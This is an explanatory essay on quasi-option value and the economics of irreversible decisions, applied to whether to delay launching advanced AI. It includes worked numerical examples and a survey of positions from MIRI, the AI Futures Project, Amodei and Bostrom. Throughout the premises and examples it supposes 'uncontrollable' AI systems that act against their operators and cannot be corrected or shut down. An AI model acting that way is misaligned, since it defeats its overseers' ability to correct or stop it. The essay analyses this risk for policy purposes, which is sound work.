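# Irreversibility, quasi-option value and the case for delaying advanced AI

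## What is claimed when people say a pause can be undone and a launch cannot?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence want to delay its most advanced forms, chiefly superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. One argument for delay is that holding back a safe system is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one. A company that holds back a safe system loses some time but can still release it later. If it releases a system nobody can control, nobody may be able to call it back. On this argument, as long as people cannot tell which kind of system they have, they should prefer the mistake they can correct.

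Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analyzed choices such as whether to develop wild land, where building permanently destroys something whose value may become clearer later. They found that the prospect of learning more gives a reason to wait that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Economists now call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The mathematical result holds only under certain conditions, and whether AI meets them is a factual question.

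### The argument in four premises

People make this kind of argument whenever someone proposes a step that is hard to reverse. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) describes the usual form, which is that the step is irreversible and will still be possible later, so people should hold off even if taking it now would be better than never taking it. For advanced AI, the argument needs four premises.

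1. If developers release an AI system and it proves uncontrollable, nobody can take it back.
2. Whoever orders a pause can lift it.
3. People will know more later about whether they can control such systems.
4. Waiting costs little next to the loss that this knowledge could prevent.

The first two premises imply that waiting leaves both courses open while release closes one, but that alone does not make waiting better. An open choice is worth having only if one might later have a new reason to choose differently, which premise 3 supplies. Premise 4 concerns what is lost by waiting. MichaelA adds that delay could also help because the step itself may become more beneficial with time, even if nobody becomes better informed. This matters for AI because research during a pause might make a system safer as well as show whether it was already safe.

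All four premises are open to doubt. The first depends on which steps in building and releasing AI are irreversible, and the second on whether a pause put in place by governments or companies would end in practice. The third depends on whether people learn about AI's harms by waiting or by using it, and on what tests, incidents and research have taught about control so far. The fourth depends on what people lose for good while they wait. Someone who grants all four can still ask why the chance to learn should favor delay, and under what conditions it does not. Someone who judges options by their worst outcomes can also ask whether the asymmetry helps them choose.

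### Launch, pause and the worst case

In this argument, a launch means putting an advanced AI system into use in a way that nobody could reverse if the system proved uncontrollable. An uncontrollable system acts against its operators' intentions, and they can neither correct it nor shut it down. This definition has the drawback of making premise 1 true of every launch by wording alone. It leaves open whether training a model, letting a company's own staff use it, selling access to it or publishing its weights counts as a launch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concedes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a single moment of launch is a simplification. He thinks there may be only a series of gradual advances and deployments, but he expects conclusions from the simple picture to carry over.

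A pause is a deliberate delay of development or launch that the people behind it intend to end later. To pause, developers can either hold off building the next system or build it and keep it out of use. A ban with no end date counts as a pause only if the people behind it intend to lift it some day.

A step is irreversible if undoing it once the result is known would be impossible, or far too difficult or expensive, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. MichaelA says a step can be fairly reversible either because its effects fade when people stop sustaining them or because people can actively undo them. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies of a model it has published. The reversibility of a pause is also a matter of degree, because the benefits of a step often shrink with delay and the opportunity to take it may close. Since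 a launch is unlikely to be wholly irreversible and a pause wholly reversible, the argument requires a pause to be sufficiently easier to undo than a launch.

It also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins 10 or loses 4 on the toss of a fair coin has an expected value of 3, so this rule favors taking it. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It favors refusing the bet, because accepting could lose 4 and refusing loses nothing. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in a given state of the world. It favors accepting, because refusing could forgo 10 while accepting could lose only 4.

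The economists' result belongs to the first rule. It requires only a chance of loss and a chance to learn, with no special aversion to disaster. Some advocates of delay use reasoning closer to maximin. Bostrom, who disagrees with them, reports that they ask whether it would not be irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. That question does not involve learning, and someone persuaded by it would want the risk itself addressed before agreeing to a launch at any date.

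### How long a delay?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ask for the longest pause. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they published on the book's website, would bar every state from developing or deploying superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. The preamble refers to preventing this "under present conditions", which leaves room for conditions to change. Bostrom describes the treaty as having unlimited duration. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes is a very long delay and with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

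MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a related draft from the same institute, gives some idea of how such a delay might end. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, and the members of an executive council, at first the United States and China, could amend the agreement by consensus. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but in that time the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Lifting the pause would therefore be a joint decision, and a state that left alone would not automatically regain its earlier freedom. The delay would also begin early in the process, since MIRI would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary calculations used to measure a run's size. It cites an estimate that by 2025 about thirty models had already used more than ten times that amount.

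*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group, describes a delay of about ten years. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios in *First look* that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. The group does not treat ten years as the maximum. The document includes a stricter alternative, Plan S. One commenter in an online discussion took Plan S to aim at more than 25 years, and a member of the AI Futures Project replied that it might even be better than the main plan.

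Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks for much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He wants slower progress and expressly not a halt to training. Two months later, in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. There he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

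Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quantifies this for the AI Futures Project. In the group's model, the 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14 days, if companies kept to them throughout, would postpone it by about two weeks. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the two-month figure assumes that the rule applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small takes "many years of slowdown". Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about premise 3, specifically how fast people learn. He does not believe that developers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the safety research.

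### Irreversibility or bad odds

Not everyone who wants delay needs to argue that a pause can be undone and a launch cannot. Suppose the only options were to launch today or give up the technology for good. The net present value of the launch is the expected value of acting now minus that of never acting, with no allowance for learning or postponement. A person who thinks it is negative would refuse the launch even if the choice were now or never, and needs no argument about keeping choices open. The asymmetry is needed only by a person who would accept a now-or-never launch but prefers to wait when waiting is allowed.

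Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse to launch because they expect catastrophe. MIRI calls it "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and Bostrom describes the pair as expecting almost certain doom. Irreversibility affects how strict they think the ban must be. They write that a breakout anywhere cannot be allowed to happen "even once", and since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, their proposed treaty also forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. They rely little on learning as events unfold. In one note, they advise against smaller first steps that would let research continue while keeping the option of shutting it down, because they are not confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

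That note concerns a different option from the one in premise 2. Pausing preserves the option to launch, while setting up monitoring and agreements as work continues preserves the option to pause. In a June 2026 blog post, covered by Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic asked for the option of a slowdown or temporary halt so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up with the technology. An appeal to "option value" can support either a halt now or preparations for a halt later, which are rival policies.

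*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), comes closer to a pure irreversibility argument. Häggström compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He wrote that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to 50, then corrected the figure to 85 after the second essay. He thinks the right thing is to stop the car. The analogy needs no estimate of how likely a fall is in the next hundred meters, because a driver can restart a car but cannot climb back out of a canyon. But stopping gets the driver past the canyon only if the fog lifts, so the argument still depends on premise 3.

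The AI Futures Project stands between the two positions. Its members find the present course alarming but still want advanced AI to be built. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, which described the plan as a temporary pause. Lifland says the goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, so his case depends on people learning during the pause and on the pause ending. He thinks the United States should end the pause early if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, and then proceed as slowly as it can without losing.

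Amodei argues on different grounds. He rejects the view of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster and holds that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks the value of a delay depends on what people accomplish during it. This matches MichaelA's second reason for waiting, that the step being delayed improves in the meantime. Amodei would have much the same reason to slow down even if a failed launch could be reversed at great expense.

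### Two lines of opposition

Bostrom disputes the idea that waiting does little harm. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes that superintelligence might prevent. For many settings of his model, the best delay is short.

The other objection is that people learn more from small steps in the real world than from waiting. MichaelA notes that people can sometimes try a weaker, more reversible version of a risky step to find out how bad the full step would be. Amodei makes a historical argument for the same view, though he now favors slowing down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that matter, and studying them for that purpose was like doing experiments on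 bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, the knowledge that would now make a pause worthwhile exists because nobody paused then. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled this kind of learning, in which people discover harms through use. Where most learning happens this way, a pause prevents people from gaining the knowledge it is supposed to provide under premise 3.

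## Why can it pay to wait even when acting now looks worthwhile?

A positive net present value is not enough to justify an irreversible step today if the planner expects to know more later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must decide whether to develop wild land before anyone knows what it is worth in its natural state. If she ignores the chance to learn, she will develop it too readily. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that planners also take irreversible steps too often when they replace uncertain quantities with averages. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

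### Keeping the choice open

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, sets out the argument as a two-period decision tree. Developing the land earns a known amount in each period. Preserving it brings a benefit that may be high or low, and the planner knows only the probabilities. The high benefit is more than development would earn in the second period, and the low benefit is less.

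If the planner develops the land at once, she collects the earnings from development in both periods but cannot reverse the decision if the land turns out to have been precious. If she preserves it and expects to learn nothing about its value, she has to plan the second period on averages, and continued preservation could bring either the high benefit or the low one. But if she will learn the value before the second period starts, she can keep the land if its value is high and develop it if its value is low. In her calculation, the second-period earnings from development then replace the low benefit.

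When developing a piece of land can't be undone, the prospect of learning more can only make waiting more attractive. A planner who would preserve the land without expecting to learn anything would also preserve it if she did expect to learn. Arrow, Fisher and Henry were interested in the cases where she should preserve it only because she expects to learn. Economists call this added reason to wait the irreversibility effect.

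Quasi-option value measures the strength of the effect. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development, a charge that exists only in the planner's calculation. A planner who ignores the chance to learn will still choose correctly if she subtracts this charge from the value of developing now. She should go ahead with projects that are still worthwhile after the subtraction. Arrow and Fisher had already made the same point, that irreversibility reduces the benefit of a step and the planner then weighs the reduced benefit against the costs as she would for any other project.

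Michael Hanemann, Fisher's colleague at Berkeley, gave quasi-option value its standard form in the 1980s. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) distinguishes it from the ordinary value of information, which is what a decision maker gains from information when free to choose any course. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1989) calls quasi-option value a *conditional* value of information, meaning what the information is worth to a planner who has held off developing the land. If she has already developed it, the information is worth nothing to her because she can no longer act on it.

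### Four values and a rule

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, turns this into a short calculation. In the first period, a planner either waits (x<sub>1</sub> = 0) or acts (x<sub>1</sub> = 1). She faces the same choice, x<sub>2</sub>, in the second period, but if she acted in the first, x<sub>2</sub> must be 1. In the model, irreversibility means only this restriction. Her payoff is u<sub>1</sub> in the first period and u<sub>2</sub> in the second. The second payoff depends on θ, which she does not know at the start and which could be the value of a forest or the controllability of an AI system. E is the expected value over the possible values of θ.

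If she acts at once, she gets

V(1) = u<sub>1</sub>(1) + E[u<sub>2</sub>(1, 1, θ)].

V(1) is the same whether or not she learns θ afterwards, but the value of waiting depends on what she can do and know later. Traeger distinguishes three cases.

- With learning, she finds out θ and then picks the better second-period choice: V<sup>l</sup>(0) = u<sub>1</sub>(0) + E[max u<sub>2</sub>(0, x<sub>2</sub>, θ)].
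- With postponement but no learning, she can still act in the second period but knows no more than before: V<sup>p</sup>(0) = u<sub>1</sub>(0) + max E[u<sub>2</sub>(0, x<sub>2</sub>, θ)].
- If the choice is now or never, holding off means never acting: V<sup>n</sup>(0) = u<sub>1</sub>(0) + E[u<sub>2</sub>(0, 0, θ)].

The first two formulas differ only in the order of E and max. With learning, the planner makes the best choice for each θ and then averages the results, while without learning she averages first and then makes the choice with the best average. Fisher and Hanemann use Jensen's inequality to show that the value with learning is never smaller than the value without it. This also follows without the inequality, because a planner who learns θ can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

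The three terms that matter for the decision are differences between these values:

- quasi-option value = V<sup>l</sup>(0) − V<sup>p</sup>(0)
- simple option value = V<sup>p</sup>(0) − V<sup>n</sup>(0)
- net present value = V(1) − V<sup>n</sup>(0)

Simple option value is never negative either, because a planner who can act later is not obliged to.

The decision rule follows in two steps. Holding off with learning is worth V<sup>n</sup>(0) plus simple option value plus quasi-option value. Acting now is worth V<sup>n</sup>(0) plus net present value. V<sup>n</sup>(0) appears on both sides and cancels, so the planner should act now only if

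net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis tests only whether net present value is above zero. This compares acting now with never acting, but for a planner who can wait, deciding later is a better alternative than never acting.

### A launch worth 20 and a wait worth 72

Suppose developers have an AI system ready to launch. With probability 0.8 it is controllable, and launching it now is worth 100. With probability 0.2 it is uncontrollable, and launching it is worth −300. Never launching is worth 0. The numbers are illustrative, and the unit can be any measure of how good or bad an outcome is.

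Launching now has a net present value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If the choice were now or never, the developers should launch.

If they wait until the second period to launch, a controllable system is worth only 90, because everyone has gone without its benefits in the meantime. An uncontrollable system still causes a loss of 300.

| If the developers hold off, then later they can | Calculation | Value |
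|---|---|---|
| do nothing (now or never) | 0 | 0 |
| launch, knowing no more than today | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 | 12 |
| learn the truth, then launch or not | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 | 72 |

Simple option value is 12 − 0 = 12, and quasi-option value is 72 − 12 = 60. They total 72, which is more than the 20 from launching now, so the developers should wait.

Looking at what waiting changes gives the same answer. Waiting reduces the gain by 10 if the system is controllable, which lowers the average by 8. It avoids a loss of 300 if the system is uncontrollable, which raises the average by 60. Waiting is therefore better by 52 on average, the difference between 72 and 20.

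If the developers will know no more in the second period than they do today, waiting is worth only the 12 from a late launch, and they should launch now for 20. This is true even though the launch is just as irreversible and the chance and size of the disaster are the same. By waiting, they would lose 8 on average without avoiding any risk, because they would launch the same system later with the same chance of disaster.

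Irreversibility without learning gives no reason to wait. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, likewise says that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. Mäler notes that when a planner can reverse a decision completely and at no cost, the prospect of better information need not enter the analysis, because she can act, learn, and undo the step if it was a mistake. The argument for waiting therefore needs both irreversibility and the prospect of learning, so it is not enough to show that a launch cannot be taken back.

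### Tests that miss most dangerous systems

Suppose the developers of an AI system use the delay to run imperfect tests. If the system is uncontrollable, the tests detect this with probability s, the detection rate. Suppose also that the tests never raise a false alarm, so a controllable system always passes. The developers launch the system if it passes and shelve it if it fails.

Holding off is then worth

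0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × (1 − s) × 300 = 12 + 60s.

At s = 1 this gives the 72 from before, and at s = 0 it gives 12. Waiting beats the 20 from acting now when 60s exceeds 8, or when s exceeds about 0.13. That threshold is the average loss from delay, 8, divided by the average loss that perfect tests would prevent, 60.

| Detection rate s | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Value of holding off | Best choice |
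|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | launch now |
| 0.1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | launch now |
| 0.25 | 15 | 12 | 27 | wait |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 42 | wait |
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 72 | wait |

The threshold is low enough that tests can justify the delay even if they miss more than four in five uncontrollable systems. At s = 0.25, the gain comes from the one time in twenty that the tests stop a launch and so avoid a loss of 300. Passing the tests gives little reassurance, since a system that passes still has nearly a 16% chance of being uncontrollable, compared with 20% before the tests. If the tests also raised false alarms, they would be worth less, because the developers would either shelve some good systems or ignore some of the warnings.

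The threshold depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With a loss of 300 at stake and a loss of only 10 from delay, even poor tests are worth waiting for. Someone who thinks the loss from delay is much larger, or that pre-launch tests reveal almost nothing about how a system will behave afterwards, can accept every step of the calculation and still want to launch now.

The row for s = 0.25 also shows why the rule needs simple option value. Quasi-option value there is 15, less than the 20 from launching now, so a developer who compared only those two numbers would launch. That would be a mistake, because waiting also keeps the chance of a late launch, which is worth 12 even without any tests. In this example, quasi-option value alone exceeds 20 only when s is above a third.

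In an example from Traeger, quasi-option value is never enough on its own to justify waiting. A project costs 1 at the start and then returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its net present value is 1. Postponing it by a period multiplies its costs and returns by a discount factor β, a number below 1 that reflects how much less the planner cares about later payoffs. Simple option value is β and quasi-option value is half of β, so each is less than the 1 she expects from acting now. Together they exceed 1 if β is above two thirds, and then she should wait. If β is lower, she should go ahead at once, although learning would still be worth something to her.

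Economists have mixed up the value of learning with the net gain from waiting. In a 1984 article, A. Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985 that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the row for s = 0.1, quasi-option value is 6, since the tests would do some good if the developers held off. But the net benefit of holding off is 18 − 20 = −2, so they should not wait.

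Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a properly structured analysis and should not be estimated separately and fed into it. A developer who has calculated that launching after tests is worth 42 has already counted the value of the tests, so adding a bonus for "keeping options open" would count it twice. Quasi-option value is a correction for people who have compared only launching now with never launching.

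### Dixit and Pindyck's measure

Economists who study business investment reached a similar idea. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) points out that firms mostly cannot recover what they spend on an investment but can often put it off while they learn about prices and costs. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, he and Avinash Dixit compare such an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price.

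Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example is a factory that makes one widget a year. A conference paper, *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), works through it using both option concepts. The factory costs 1,600 to build. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year the price will be either 100 or 300 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of 600. Committing today to build next year is worth 545. Waiting to see the price, and building only if it is 300, is worth 773.

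Dixit and Pindyck define the option value of waiting as the value of being able to choose now or later, after learning more, minus the value of having to choose now or never. Here it is 772.7 − 600, or about 173. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which is 772.7 − 545.5, or about 227. The firm should wait under either measure, but the two numbers are not interchangeable.

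In Traeger's notation, Dixit and Pindyck's measure is

max{V(1), V<sup>l</sup>(0)} − max{V(1), V<sup>n</sup>(0)}.

For the AI launch with perfect information, Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 72 − 20 = 52, while quasi-option value is 60. The difference of 8 is the average loss from delay, which their measure subtracts and quasi-option value leaves out. In this example, 52 is also the ordinary value of information, the most the developers should pay for perfect tests, because they would expect 20 from launching now without the tests and 72 from waiting with them.

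The two measures also call for different decision rules. If Dixit and Pindyck's measure is positive, the planner should wait. If it is zero, she can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and act if net present value is positive. Quasi-option value can be positive even when she should act now. With a detection rate of 0.1, for example, it is 6 while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is zero. She therefore has to add simple option value to quasi-option value and compare the total with net present value. Traeger thinks Dixit and Pindyck's measure is more straightforward for making decisions, but he prefers quasi-option value for understanding the trade-off because it measures the gain from learning separately.

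Fisher, one of the inventors of quasi-option value, thought for some years that the two measures were the same. He offered a proof in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). He subtracted the value of the best choice without learning from the value of the best choice with learning, then canceled the terms they had in common. That step is valid only if the planner would wait in both cases, but in the AI example her best choice without learning is to launch now. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the measures agree only in special cases, and according to the conference paper, Fisher conceded the point the same year.

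The terms are still used inconsistently. The OECD manual cites Traeger on the difference between the two measures, but then defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of either developing now or preserving permanently, whichever is greater. In the AI example, that gives Dixit and Pindyck's measure of 52 rather than 60. When someone claims that the option value of delaying a technology is large, it matters which measure they mean, because only Dixit and Pindyck's already subtracts what is lost by delaying.

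### No fear of disaster required

The developers in the AI example are risk-neutral, so they give the loss of 300 no extra weight and would be as happy with a certain 20 as with the gamble of launching now. They wait because waiting has the higher average payoff, not because they dislike risk.

By Fisher's account, he and Arrow added the prefix "quasi" to distinguish their value from the "option value" that the economist Burton Weisbrod had introduced in 1964. Weisbrod's value is the extra amount people would pay to keep something such as a park available when they are unsure whether they will want to use it. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that it comes from risk aversion, the preference for a certain amount over a gamble with the same average. Arrow and Fisher derived theirs under risk neutrality, from learning over time. Fisher also notes that Weisbrod's option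 value can be negative, while theirs cannot.

Risk aversion can still enter through the payoffs. Fisher and Hanemann remark that a planner may measure benefits in money or in utility, a scale of how much outcomes matter to the person deciding. If she thinks losing 300 is more than three times as bad as gaining 100 is good, she can enter a loss larger than 300 in the table. That would raise the value of learning and lower the net present value of launching now. If the net present value fell below zero, she would refuse to launch even if the choice were now or never.

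The argument depends on average outcomes, so it can justify a launch that many supporters of delay would find appalling. With a detection rate of 0.25, the developers wait, run their tests and then launch a system that still has nearly a one-in-six chance of being uncontrollable. Supporters of delay who object to even a one-in-ten risk would need a different rule.

### How large the effect is

The mathematics shows that quasi-option value is never negative, but not how large it is. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) tried to estimate it for a wild relative of corn that researchers had found in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Unlike ordinary corn, the plant grows back every year, and it resists several serious viruses. Developing the land would have wiped it out.

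Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would lead to a cheaper kind of corn, with a benefit of at most $6.82 billion. They gave development a 90% chance of some benefit, up to $7 billion. On average, the future benefits were $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. On these figures, a planner who ignored learning would develop at once if the immediate benefits of development were any greater than those of preservation. A planner who took learning into account would do so only if they were greater by more than the option value, which came to $0.328 billion.

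They call the example partly hypothetical, and many of its inputs are assumptions. They also admit to cheating a little, because they already knew the plant existed. Still, it shows that learning can be worth a lot even when the facts would probably favor development, as long as the planner thinks she might learn something that changes her mind.

Other estimates differ widely. The OECD manual reports a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justifies more conservation but matters considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In another study, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents wanted compensation for deciding now instead of a year later, after learning more, and it came to over three quarters of what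 they would pay for the cleanup. According to the manual, the size of these estimates probably matters less than whether allowing for waiting and learning changes the decision.

In the AI launch example, waiting is better than launching now, by a wide margin when the tests are good and a narrow one when they are poor. But the example relies on two assumptions that Fisher and Hanemann had to make about wild land. The first is that benefits are proportional to the amount of land developed, so the best plan is to develop all of it or none. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose an amount in between. The AI example is similarly restricted, since the developers either launch or do not. The second assumption is that what the planner learns does not depend on whether she develops. Fisher and Hanemann thought this reasonable for a wild species, because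 people discover its value by research and not by building on its habitat. The AI example likewise assumes that developers can learn as much by testing an unreleased system as by using it.

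## When does the chance to learn not favor caution?

The 1974 result assumes that the choice is all-or-nothing, that learning does not depend on the choice, and that only development can leave the planner with a mistake she cannot correct. Many real decisions break at least one of these assumptions, and economists have spent decades studying how much of the result holds without them. Sometimes the prospect of learning favors the bolder step.

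### Choosing an amount

Letting the planner develop only part of the land does not by itself change the result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) considers a planner who can develop any fraction of a tract, where the benefits in each period depend only on how much land is developed and how much is wild. If she expects to learn before the second period what the wild land is worth, she never develops more in the first period than she otherwise would. She develops strictly less if there is some chance of finding out that she developed too much.

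The reason is clearest for a single extra acre developed today. If the news later favors development, she has lost nothing, because she would have developed the acre anyway. If the news favors the forest, she would like to turn the acre back into forest and cannot. Better information makes both kinds of news more decisive, but only news that favors the forest changes her view of the acre, so on average developing it today looks worse. Graham-Tomasi's 1993 paper shows that this effect vanishes if every message she might receive would leave her wanting to develop more, or if every message would leave her wanting to stop.

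The economist Larry Epstein turned this reasoning into a general test in 1980. Call the first-period amount x<sub>1</sub>, and let J be the best payoff she can expect from the second period, given x<sub>1</sub> and what she believes by then. The slope of J is the change in that payoff from one more unit of x<sub>1</sub>. Better information spreads out her possible later beliefs without changing their average. If the slope is a concave function of those beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average, so she chooses a smaller x<sub>1</sub>. If it is convex, she chooses a larger one. The slope for the extra acre is concave because it stays at zero for good news and falls below zero as the news gets worse.

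For pollution, the slope may meet neither of Epstein's conditions. In the forest example, today's choice affects tomorrow only by limiting what the planner can do, but carbon dioxide emitted today also does harm tomorrow whatever anyone then decides. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither condition, so Epstein's theorem does not settle whether a government should emit more or less. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of warming. For most parameter values, they found that governments should cut emissions *less* now if they expect better information about the damage than if they expect none.

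### A case where learning means less prevention

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when this happens. In their model, society consumes a free good that may prove toxic, in amounts c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> over two periods. A fraction δ of the first period's consumption is still in the environment in the second. Each unit present then does x of damage, and nobody knows x at the start. The second-period payoff is

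v(c<sub>2</sub> − x(δc<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>)),

where v is a utility function that flattens as consumption rises. Researchers report some evidence about x before society chooses c<sub>2</sub>. Prevention in this model means keeping c<sub>1</sub> low.

Their numerical example sets δ at 0.9 and lets x be 1.15 or 0.8 with equal probability, so the harm from consuming the good in the second period is either slightly more or slightly less than the benefit. Utility in both periods is (100 + c)<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose γ is 2 and the evidence will raise the probability of one value of x from 0.5 to 0.7. Solving the example gives these amounts.

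| What society expects | Best first-period consumption |
|---|---|
| No evidence before the second period | 2.9 |
| Evidence, and it can remove the pollution later | 4.0 |
| Evidence, and it cannot remove the pollution | 3.1 |

Irreversibility lowers consumption from 4.0 to 3.1, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would expect, but this is still above the 2.9 that is optimal without learning. The prospect of learning therefore justifies slightly more pollution today, even though society cannot clean up what it emits. For intermediate strengths of evidence the curve dips and then rises again, so Gollier and colleagues call the overall effect ambiguous for this utility function.

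Besides irreversibility, the prospect of learning affects caution in two opposing ways. Evidence will let society match its later consumption to the true damage, so people can expect to be better off on average, which makes sacrifice now seem less necessary. But later consumption will also depend on what researchers find, which makes the future more variable from today's standpoint, and people who save more when their future becomes riskier will want to hold back now. Economists call this trait prudence and measure it by P = −v‴/v″, while they measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′. Gollier and colleagues prove that when the risk is small, or when the damage can take only two values, the motive to hold back outweighs the opposing one if and only if P is at least twice A.

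For the utility function in the example, A is γ/(100 + c) and P is (1 + γ)/(100 + c), so P is more than twice A when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.5, the prospect of the evidence reduces first-period consumption by more than half, and by even more if the pollution is permanent. At γ = 1, the two forces cancel, and learning matters only through irreversibility. Many climate models of the 1990s assumed γ = 1, which may be why the prospect of learning made little difference to policy in them.

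Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to the same paper, so we can't assume it is below 1. The result also weakens outside one standard family of utility functions, in which risk tolerance rises linearly with consumption. For any other utility function, better information calls for more prevention of some risks and less of others. Gollier and Treich, in a book chapter on the same question, say that the prescription to keep more flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of such competing effects.

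### How special are the exceptions?

Two of the economists behind quasi-option value thought this conclusion too pessimistic. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that critics have treated sufficient conditions as necessary, and that the irreversibility effect may still hold when Epstein's test fails.

Narain and colleagues make the same complaint about a condition that the French economists Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in 1984. When the two periods' benefits are added together and today's choice only limits tomorrow's, the irreversibility effect holds if the planner's total expected payoff, as a function of today's choice, has a single peak. Freixas and Laffont supported the claim that this condition was also necessary with an example in which one payoff follows a cosine wave. Narain and colleagues straighten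 the end of the wave, and the irreversibility effect returns even though the single-peak condition is still violated. They add that most plausible benefit functions would have a single peak anyway.

The disagreement over Gollier, Jullien and Treich is narrower than it looks. Every improvement in information favors prevention only if their condition holds. If it fails, some improvement will favor less prevention, but not necessarily the one a government expects. A government with a specific model and research program can calculate whether the learning it expects favors prevention. The theorem matters to someone who wants to claim, without calculating, that the prospect of learning always supports holding back.

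Narain and colleagues accept one economically ordinary exception, which Epstein had found. A person divides her wealth among three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return. Savings from the second earn an uncertain return, but she learns something about it before choosing how much to save then. Saving more at the start keeps her options open, because she can invest later only what she has kept. Yet if she strongly prefers steady consumption, expecting to learn makes her save less at the start. The information will help her divide the remaining money better, and she takes part of that gain early by consuming more in the first period.

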